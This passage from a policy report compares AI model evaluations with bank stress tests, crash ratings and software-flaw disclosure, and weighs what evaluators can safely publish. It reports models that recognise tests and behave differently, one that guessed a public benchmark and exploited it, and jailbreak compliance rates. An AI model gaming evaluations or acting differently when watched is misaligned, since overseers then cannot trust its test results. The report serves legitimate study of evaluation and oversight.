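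The banks then did unusually well in that year's test. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported in June that their total capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. Having months to study the models may have helped the banks, but the result also depended on the scenario and their profits. They also had less to gain than usual from gaming the test, because their buffers were frozen.

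Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. It will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models, and will average each bank's results over two years. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the averaging starts in 2028, and that the Fed expects it to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr cast the only vote against and warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, thought the Fed should stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to look for weaknesses.

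The reforms are too recent to show whether banks will game the published models. The best historical evidence comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that stood behind much of the American mortgage market. From 2002 their regulator used a stress test whose formulas were public. Both companies were still passing it in 2008, but the government had to take them over that September. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the mortgage model they examined while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. This supports Barr's worry about stagnation more than the worry about gaming, because the test would have gone out of date even if neither company had tried to exploit it.

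Secrecy doesn't reliably keep a test unpredictable either. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala showed in 2016 that the Fed's projected losses for each bank were highly correlated from one year to the next, even though the scenarios changed and the models were still largely secret. Banks could predict much of their result from the previous one. A supervisor that wants an informative test has to keep changing it, whether or not it publishes the old version.

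Timing also affects whether banks can prepare for the test. Under the old timetable, the Fed tested the loans a bank held on 31 December and released the final scenario in February, when it was too late for the bank to change them. Publishing draft scenarios in October would give banks time to adjust unless the Fed also tested the loans held on an earlier date. 鲍 reports that the final rules change the test's calendar. An AI institute could similarly wait until a model is ready for testing before announcing its method, although publishing old AI tests can still spoil future ones.

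### The records of Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day the bank failed. In late April the Fed published a review, led by Barr, of its own supervision of the bank, along with examination letters and ratings that would normally have stayed secret.

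The records were embarrassing for the bank and for the Fed. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings from supervisors about its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had downgraded its management in 2022 but still considered its access to cash satisfactory. Barr's review found that they hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and hadn't acted forcefully enough on the problems they found.

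It is hard to tell whether publishing the 31 findings earlier would have helped. Depositors might have moved their money gradually, and managers might have fixed the problems to avoid embarrassment, or the run might have happened sooner. The bank's large losses on bonds were already visible in its public accounts, and most depositors seem to have ignored them until March. The Fed's stress test wouldn't have helped much, since the bank wasn't yet subject to it and lost money because interest rates rose, while the recent scenarios had assumed that rates would stay low or fall.

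American law makes such a review mandatory when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. An inspector general must then investigate the cause and publish a report. AI has no equivalent requirement, and METR could publish its account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI invited it in.

State institutes could adopt a similar rule even if they keep most findings confidential. If criminals used Larch to shut down a hospital, the institute would have to publish what it had found about Larch before release and what it had told the developer. People could then see whether the institute had missed the danger or the developer had ignored a warning. The rule would rarely expose commercial secrets, because it would apply only after serious incidents, and it would make both evaluators and developers more careful. Its main weakness is that investigators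 may never find out which model an attacker used, whereas a bank's failure is obvious. The agreement would therefore have to define a serious incident in advance, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether one has occurred.

### Where the comparison fails

Bank supervisors can compare very different businesses because losses at all of them reduce capital. A mortgage lender and a trading firm can both be $2 billion short of the capital they need. AI evaluators have no common unit for how much a model helps with a biological weapon, how easily people can get past its safeguards and how likely it is to deceive its developer. An institute could combine the three into one number, but experts would disagree about the weights, and a developer could raise its total by working on whichever of the three was easiest to improve.

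A bank with a shortfall also knows how to fix it. It can sell shares or stop paying dividends, and raising the missing amount mostly solves the problem the test identified. If the institute reported that Larch was too willing to help attackers, the developer could add safeguards, but nobody could calculate in advance how many would be enough. Publishing a result pressures a company to fix the problem, and this works best when the company knows how. Otherwise, a developer may be tempted to fix only the test result. The institute should still publish the result, but it should also say what evidence would change its conclusion.

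Much of the secrecy in banking exists because of bank runs. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years at a time, so even a sound one can't repay everybody at once. If enough depositors expect the others to withdraw, each has reason to withdraw first, and these withdrawals make the bank fail. A false rumour can therefore destroy a healthy bank, and an accurate but alarming rating can destroy a weak one that might have recovered.

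A bad test result doesn't affect an AI model this way. If every customer stopped using Larch after reading the institute's report, the model would be no more dangerous than before, and probably less. The company could suffer badly, and might cut its safety staff if it ran short of money. But shareholders can't demand their money back as depositors can. They can only sell their shares to someone else, so the company has more time to respond.

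The closest equivalent to a bank run in AI is a race between developers. If METR reports that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up, and each has more reason to do so if it expects the others to. As with depositors, everyone might be better off if nobody moved first. But secrecy protects less against a race than against a bank run, because developers who hear nothing about a rival may assume it is ahead, whereas depositors who hear nothing mostly leave their money where it is. Anthropic's own stock market filing also pointed to dramatic acceleration, so it would be hard to blame METR for any racing that followed.

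## Can evaluators test without the maker's consent? The record of vehicle crash testing

Crash testers can buy the cars they test, so they seldom need the power that bank supervisors have to order a bank to hand over its records. Car buyers don't sign a confidentiality agreement, so the carmaker has no contract with which to stop a buyer from crashing the car and publishing the result.

Three programmes do most of this work in the United States and Europe, and all three publish ratings of named models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that also writes legal safety standards, has run the New Car Assessment Program since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund, has rated cars since 1995. Euro NCAP, whose members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published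 its first results in 1997.

### How crash testers get their cars

NHTSA buys its cars anonymously from dealers, according to Autobytel. IIHS says it does the same, "just like an ordinary consumer" (*About our tests*). Euro NCAP also buys anonymously when a model is already on sale, and tells the manufacturer which cars it bought only once they are at the laboratory (*The Car Selection Explained*). The manufacturer then confirms the specification, and can ask for a newer part if production has changed. These checks catch mistakes without giving the manufacturer any say over publication.

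IIHS posts its test protocols online, along with design files for parts of its equipment (IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information*). Carmakers know how Euro NCAP will test and assess their cars, but they don't control how it selects the cars. Independent laboratories do the testing (Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*). In an IIHS frontal test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph. Engineers measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin, read the sensors in the dummy, and look for smears of greasepaint that show what its head and knees struck.

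Manufacturers do supply or sponsor some cars. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2017), they can nominate a model for an IIHS test and may reimburse the institute for the car, but IIHS still buys it. They can also pay for a Euro NCAP assessment. If the car isn't on sale yet, Euro NCAP picks one at random from early production, and it only tests cars the manufacturer could legally sell to the public.

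A sponsor can't easily suppress a bad Euro NCAP result. Under the *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol*, a sponsor that withdraws may have to pay all the costs so far. An older version required manufacturers that took over a test from another sponsor to accept publication within three months of the first deliveries, and if the rating was late, the car became eligible for testing anyway. By contrast, the companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing.

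IIHS bases some ratings on tests that manufacturers run. The manufacturer submits video, photographs and sensor data in confidence. IIHS keeps only summary figures for publication and destroys the rest once it has settled the rating (IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024)). It rarely accepts such tests from manufacturers it has no experience with. This is fairly close to publishing a conclusion while keeping the evidence private, but IIHS has a safeguard that METR lacks, since it can always buy the car and crash it.

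### What happened when testers published

Euro NCAP's first results, in February 1997, covered seven small cars. The best earned three stars out of four for protecting the people inside, and the Rover 100 earned one. Carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get four stars, but Volvo's S40 got four that July. Rover stopped making the 100 by the end of the year, though the design dated from 1980 and would have been retired soon anyway.

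In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, as when a car clips a tree. IIHS first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury models. Only three earned one of the top two ratings, and four earned the lowest, although such cars had done well in the older frontal tests. Manufacturers improved their cars' structures and airbags, and most vehicles soon earned good ratings.

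Side protection improved in a similar way. About one in five vehicles earned a good rating when IIHS began its side tests in 2003, and nearly all current designs would earn one. IIHS gives its tests much of the credit. They probably helped, but the government also tightened its legal standard for side crashes during this period, so it is hard to say how much.

Drivers of cars with better ratings are also less likely to die in crashes. IIHS found that a driver in a car rated good in its original frontal test was 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than a driver in one rated poor. For left-side crashes the difference was 70%, and cars with the two middle ratings fell in between, as expected if the ratings measure real differences in protection. The newer small overlap rating was a much weaker predictor, with a difference of 12% across all frontal crashes.

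These are the institute's own figures, but a Swedish study supports the same conclusion. Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall (2010) found that the risk of fatal injury was 68% lower, plus or minus 32 percentage points, in cars with five Euro NCAP stars than in cars with two. Tingvall had chaired Euro NCAP, so this isn't fully independent evidence either.

Some carmakers designed to the test. The first small overlap test hit only the driver's side, and they mostly strengthened that side. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and most vehicles now do well on both sides. This gaming was fairly benign because it still made drivers safer, and IIHS could catch it by changing the test.

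Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where one car produced up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. AI evaluators face a similar problem with models that can detect when they are being tested.

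A tester that doesn't need consent can still be sued. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because it tipped up in sharp turns. Suzuki sued in 1996, accusing the magazine of rigging the test, and the two sides settled in 2004 without any payment. A magazine with fewer readers might have given in. Publishing the protocol in advance also makes it harder to accuse a tester of inventing a test to make one product fail.

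### Crash reports that companies can redact

NHTSA can buy a car to test, but it depends on companies for information about road crashes that involve automated driving. Since 2021 it has ordered them to report such crashes, and it publishes the reports. But a company can claim that three items are confidential business information: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash.

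Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for its crash narratives. Readers could see when and roughly where a crash happened and how badly anyone was hurt, but not what the car did. Waymo, which ran a much larger driverless taxi service, let NHTSA publish its narratives and kept expanding. The Washington Post sued for the withheld details, and Tesla argued in 2025 that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its system worked. That may be true, but other road users have good reason to want the same information.

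An amended order that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They also no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Companies could still keep the crash narrative out of the published reports, and Tesla did so for its new robotaxi service in Austin that year. The same agency therefore publishes detailed results when it buys and crashes a car itself, but omits the narrative, the most useful part of a report, when the information comes from the company.

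### What CAISI publishes about Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the closest AI equivalent of crash tests. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so CAISI can run the models without asking. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It checked its setup by reproducing two of the developer's published results. The 21-page report names the model and gives its scores on nine benchmarks, with margins of error and the computing budgets for the main agent tests. It also includes the embarrassing result that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests that involved developing software attacks.

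This independence let CAISI contradict a developer. DeepSeek's own figures showed its V4 Pro model performing about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found the model was about eight months behind, using tests it had committed to in advance, some of them non-public. CAISI also reported that an earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American comparison models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

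CAISI has published nothing comparable about an unreleased American model since 2024, but these reports do name American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on a test of developing software attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for these capability tests with some safeguards switched off that stay on in the public versions, so it can publish a named American model's score even from a version that ordinary customers can't use. It doesn't publish a conclusion about whether any of those models is dangerous. Its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, published later that month, didn't name the American models.

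| | GLM-5.2 | American models in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| Named scores? | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of safeguards? | Yes | Yes, on released versions |
| Check of the developer's own claims? | Yes | No |
| Overall assessment of the model? | Yes | Only as a comparison |

Government policy explains at least part of the difference. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but if NHTSA rated only imported cars, Americans would have trouble choosing between a Ford and a Chevrolet. Budd (2026) praised the DeepSeek research for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and the same argument applies to unsafe American ones.

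The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the developers or by evaluators they select. "Entirely" goes too far, given CAISI's work on Chinese models, but the claim is nearly true of American models before release. The federation wants a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund independent evaluators. There has been some progress on published protocols. In November the renamed centre asked for public comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring uplift, or how much a model helps somebody do a task.

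### Terms of service

Anyone can open an account and test most released American models, but the customer gets a service that runs on the developer's computers, under the developer's terms. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, forbade customers to bypass its protective measures, but a tester has to try to bypass them to find out whether they work.

A developer can enforce such a rule without suing, by closing the tester's account. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its model would reproduce frames from films. Southen and Gary Marcus still published their findings in January 2024, but a less persistent tester might have stopped.

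Older software contracts went further and restricted publication. In the early 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published a test in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle began forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its approval. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 now voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act doesn't clearly protect organisations, and it doesn't stop a company from closing an account over the testing itself.

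*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other outside bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't protect only researchers it favors. The proposal's weakness is that the promises are voluntary. The US Copyright Office considered a narrower legal protection in 2024 but declined to recommend it, partly because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' terms and not from copyright law.

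A legislature could go further by giving public evaluators a right to buy access through ordinary accounts and voiding any contract term that restricts their tests or what they publish. This would burden developers very little, because evaluators would reveal only what a determined customer could discover.

### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious problem with testing by purchase is that nobody can buy an unreleased model. Crash ratings often come out when a car is on sale. That is tolerable because an unsafe car does harm one crash at a time and the manufacturer can recall it, whereas a developer can't recall downloaded weights. Testing by purchase is therefore a poor replacement for early access but a useful backup. If the company behind Larch, the invented model, knew that the institute would test the public version on launch day and publish the scores, it would gain less by blocking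 an earlier report.

Hosted models can also change after the test. IIHS carries a rating over to the next model year only if no design change would affect it, and it asks manufacturers about changes every year. The developer could loosen Larch's safeguards overnight without telling anyone, so the institute would have to repeat its tests often and publish the date and model version for each. It should also use accounts that the developer can't identify, because otherwise the developer could give it a more cautious version.

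An outsider sees less of a model than a crash tester sees of a car. If the institute tests Larch through a public account and it fails nine hacking exercises, the institute may not know whether Larch couldn't solve them or its safeguards got in the way. Testing downloaded weights avoids part of this problem. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they published their report a few days before the deadline for releasing its weights. Even with the weights, an evaluator can't see how the developer trained the model or what happens inside the company.

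Crash testers can also check their ratings against records of thousands of road deaths. Nobody can yet check an AI model's hacking score against real attacks in the same way, partly because attacks are hard to trace to a particular model.

Ratings also put pressure on carmakers because buyers want to survive a crash. The danger from Larch falls mostly on other people, and some customers might prefer the model with the higher hacking score. Euro NCAP's early history suggests that ratings put less pressure on companies when the danger is to others. It rated protection for pedestrians separately from protection for occupants. A car first got five stars for protecting occupants in 2001, but none got the maximum four for protecting pedestrians until 2005, and many popular cars still did badly. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the two into one overall rating so that carmakers could no longer advertise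 five stars while neglecting pedestrians.

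## Which findings about frontier models are dangerous or self-defeating to publish

Publishing a finding about a frontier model can help attackers, spoil the test that produced the finding, or show rivals which research is worth copying. Evaluators can avoid much of this harm without keeping the whole finding secret.

### Results that could help an attacker

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Suppose the institute asks Larch, the invented model, 50 questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and its biologists judge that 12 of the answers would really help a novice. An attacker could learn what to ask from the questions, get the help from the answers, and use the biologists' marks to tell which answers to believe. Publishing only the score of 12 out of 50 and the conclusion that Larch gives novices dangerous help would reveal none of this.

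Researchers who study biological risks tend to publish their results but withhold details that could help someone cause harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. It gives aggregate results and leaves out operational detail. *BioDisclose* (2026), which measures how much sensitive biomedical information models give away, releases more. It provides the marking scheme, the analysis code, results for each model and descriptions of the 24 scenarios, with placeholders for restricted substances, quantities and procedures. Outsiders can therefore check how the researchers calculated the totals but can't fully check whether the researchers marked the answers correctly.

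Even publishing only a conclusion carries some risk, because it may give the idea to someone who hadn't thought of using AI. The novice study calls this an attention hazard, but argues that concealing the result would leave people unprepared for a rapidly changing risk. That argument is probably right. Developers already discuss biological weapons in their system cards, so an attacker learns very little from another warning, while a health ministry needs to know how soon to prepare.

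Naming the model is riskier, since it tells an attacker which one to use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist jailbreaks from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, compromises by giving each system an overall grade but publishing results for each type of hazard only as totals across all systems. Readers could learn that a system is easy to jailbreak, but not that it is weakest on chemical weapons. MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, a rule that gives little weight to the benefits of publishing. Child-safety experts told the consortium that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that deal with such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish those results later, with margins of error.

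CAISI has been bolder about Chinese models. It disclosed that GLM-5.2 never refused to help with software attacks, even though nobody could add safeguards to the copies already downloaded. CAISI may have reasoned that attackers would discover this within minutes anyway. But then a similar finding about an American model that runs on its developer's servers hardly seems too dangerous to publish once the developer has had time to fix the problem.

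### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers give companies that time through a well-tested practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a date for publication. Under the policy that Google's Project Zero team adopted in 2021, the maker normally gets 90 days. If it fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If it misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days. Without a deadline, a maker could postpone publication forever and would have much less reason to fix anything.

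In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product the flaw is in and when the deadline expires. It gives no technical details at that point. An AI institute could similarly announce that it had found a weakness in Larch's safeguards and would describe it in 90 days. The institute should also warn other developers privately, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

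Delaying publication for ninety days works for safeguards but not for dangerous knowledge. If Larch can explain how to make a pathogen, the developer can block questions about it, but the answers will be just as dangerous after the delay. The institute should publish its conclusion and keep the answers secret indefinitely.

An open-ended exception for dangerous information is easy to abuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee sign a written justification each time it restricts something, covering who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, and whether redaction would be enough. The committee would also set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction. A public log would record the kind of material withheld and when the review was due, and people could contest the decision. A developer that claimed "information hazard"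 to hide bad news would at least have to make that claim again at the review.

### Questions that leak into training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If an evaluator publishes its questions and answers, a later model may learn them during training and then recall the answers instead of working them out. Suppose 16 of the institute's 40 hacking exercises had leaked and Larch had memorised the answers to all 16. Its 31 successes would then include only 15 of the 24 exercises it hadn't seen, so its success rate on unseen exercises would be 62.5%, not 77.5%.

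Leaked test data is a common problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence of it in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a 2026 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models. Leaks are therefore a particular problem for tests of frontier models, which are often among the largest.

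Questions can also leak even if the evaluator never publishes them. An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers must send its questions there, normally in a form the developer can read. The developer can promise not to store them, but it could still train on them by mistake. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods of outside testing protected evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

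Evaluators therefore hold some questions back. MLCommons keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed for its AILuminate safety benchmark, and can add them as older ones become less useful. But outsiders can't spot badly written questions or wrong answer keys in a hidden set. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a few sample questions immediately and the rest when it retires them.

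The evaluator can also publish a hash of the secret questions before the test. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. When it releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered them.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from AISI, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than that developer's older ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is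 no longer Anthropic's latest, so current models may well do better still.

These figures come from asking the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be being tested in about 9% of transcripts. It probably suspected a test more often than that, since a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

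The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a robot. Where researchers could read their reasoning, the models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those with continuous control. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a safety test that the model always recognised would make it look much safer than it is. But the most obvious hazards may make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a test, guessed that the testers wanted the task done, and carried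 on with the unsafe action.

Experiments that add or remove suspicion of being tested in a model's written reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one that changed how often models acted covertly and another that found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. The bias can also go in the other direction, because a model may misbehave if it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences, as Li and colleagues point out.

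Recognizing a test can also help a model cheat. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of web research. Li and colleagues cite this as a case of a model exploiting its recognition of a test. Published tests are especially vulnerable because a model with web access may find discussions of the questions, or even the answers.

Published descriptions of test methods might also influence later models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested. But if an institute kept its methods secret for this reason, readers could not judge its results. It would do better to describe the method in general terms after the test, keep the individual scenarios secret, and report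 how easily the model could recognise them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That refusal was worth publishing because readers then knew not to be reassured by the model's good behaviour.

### Findings that are themselves the secret

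A finding can help rivals even if it doesn't explain how to do anything. Suppose a rival could spend $50 million testing a training idea that would save it $300 million if it worked. If the rival gives the idea a 10% chance, the expected saving is $30 million, so it won't run the test. If an evaluator then reports that the idea worked for Larch's maker, and the rival raises its estimate to 60%, the expected saving becomes $180 million and the test is worth running.

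*A two-year moat, copied in two weeks* (Neely, 2026) describes how the internet company Cloudflare took two weeks to copy an AI product that a smaller company, TypeSafe AI, had spent two years building. Cloudflare's Michelle Chen said the hard part was over once TypeSafe had shown what the product was. This is weak evidence about research secrets, because customers could see TypeSafe's product, while a training method stays inside the company. But it suggests that discovering what to build can take far longer than building it.

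A finding is most dangerous to publish when it is specific and surprising. Developers were already using AI to speed up their research, so METR's overall estimate for Anthropic probably gave rivals fewer new ideas than the evidence Anthropic removed would have.

Nobody seems to have measured how long such information stays valuable. A Texas court case shows that it can lose its value without leaking. CreateAI, a former developer of self-driving trucks, accused a company founded by its former chief executive of taking trade secrets, including its methods for labelling road images. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) explains that the newer company used a different type of neural network that needed far less labelling. In September 2026 an appeals court found that the evidence supported the view that CreateAI's labelling conventions weren't much use to the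 newer company. The ruling was preliminary and also relied on other grounds, so it doesn't mean that old technology automatically loses protection.

Some AI secrets stay valuable after a developer replaces a model. Larch's launch date is worth nothing to competitors after the launch, and its exact size matters less once a better model is out. But the developer may use the same training method for its next three models, and a rival that learned it a year later could still save a lot of money.

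### What a delay can achieve

Information about risk also goes out of date. At the pace AISI estimated, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can handle grows almost sixfold in a year. A hospital that reads about Larch's hacking ability a year late will have spent that year preparing for the wrong attacks. The institute should therefore publish its conclusion, and scores that don't reveal a method, no later than Larch's release.

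A delay makes more sense for the supporting evidence. The institute could release details specific to Larch after six months or when the developer replaces the model, whichever comes first. Evidence about methods the developer still uses would need a longer delay, with a fixed date for an independent reviewer to decide whether the secret is still worth protecting. The evidence would come too late to affect Larch's launch, but outsiders could still check whether the institute's judgement had been sound, much as Turner's team did with old antidepressant trials.

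Readers also need to know that findings are coming. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes the option of disclosing which developer an evaluator reviewed, why and when, without any findings. That would be a poor final report but a useful first notice if it gave a date for publishing the findings. Without that date, a developer could keep extending the delay and nobody outside would notice.

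### Google's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. AVERI, the auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from the AILuminate reserve set. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. Both used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

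The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. In outline, it works like this:

1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. Checking this fingerprint is called attestation.
2. Each side compares the fingerprint with the software it expects.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Both approve the code that will run.
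4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen.

The design normally protects both sides unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Each side was supposed to hide code only if it used approved functions that couldn't send data out. Meeting this condition would have taken Google's engineers a great deal of extra work, so AVERI let some proprietary code go unchecked. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source code. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". There is no sign that Google did see them, but AVERI had to trust Google more than that sentence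 suggests.

Secure hardware can also fail because of ordinary software mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of a different enclave system found 28 problems, eight of them serious. For example, some configuration files were loaded after the chip had taken the system's fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run hostile code without changing the fingerprint.

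The public learned nothing about Gemini's safety from the pilot. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The model was Google's cheapest and fastest of an older generation, small enough to run on a single chip. A frontier model would need many enclaves working together, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step. The pilot was still an advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was now the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost.

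The method could be especially useful to governments. An institute with classified questions about nuclear weapons can't safely send them to a company's ordinary servers, but it might send them to an enclave it had thoroughly checked. CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to work on this kind of testing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement describes research into methods and doesn't report any tests. This type of agreement may allow CAISI to withhold some of the joint results.

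### Proof of which model was tested

Readers of a published score may also wonder whether the developer later sold the same model it supplied for testing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in an enclave so that outsiders can check the result. The developer would publish a hash of Larch's weights, and the enclave would sign a statement linking that hash to the test and the score. Outsiders could then verify that a specific test was run on a specific model and that nobody changed the results, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.

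They still couldn't be sure that customers were using the same weights unless the public service also ran in enclaves. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that this kind of attestation works only on certain graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The developer could also change Larch's instructions or outer safeguards without touching the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, would remove the need to trust the chip maker. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and that producing them for a frontier model would take orders of magnitude more computing than is commercially viable. Existing methods also prove the answer of a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. According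 to *FlashProve-Next*, the real model sometimes gives a different answer, and then even an honest developer can't produce a proof.

| Method | What a reader can verify | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of secret questions | After their release, that nobody changed them | That the evaluator used them and marked the answers fairly |
| Google's double-blind pilot | Nothing about Gemini's safety | Google's and AVERI's accounts of the test |
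| CAISI's work with OpenMined | Nothing yet | Any results CAISI later reports |
| Attested test with a published score | Which weights took which test, and the score | The chip maker, any unchecked software, and that customers get the same model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a specific model gave a specific answer | That the questions were good and customers get the same model |

None of these methods would have helped much with METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which relied on interviews and internal records as well as benchmark scores. They also leave the two sides to decide who sees the result, but PySyft makes them decide this when they submit their code, before anyone knows the score. A developer could agree in advance that Larch's score will go to the public as well as to the institute. The side that hosts the enclave can switch it off, so the institute should be the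 host.

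## Would developers withdraw access if evaluators could publish more?

An enclave or a delayed report helps only if the developer agrees to the test. In Britain and the United States the developer can refuse, so an evaluator might lose some access for every extra right to publish. OpenAI openly made such a trade with METR over GPT-5.6 Sol.

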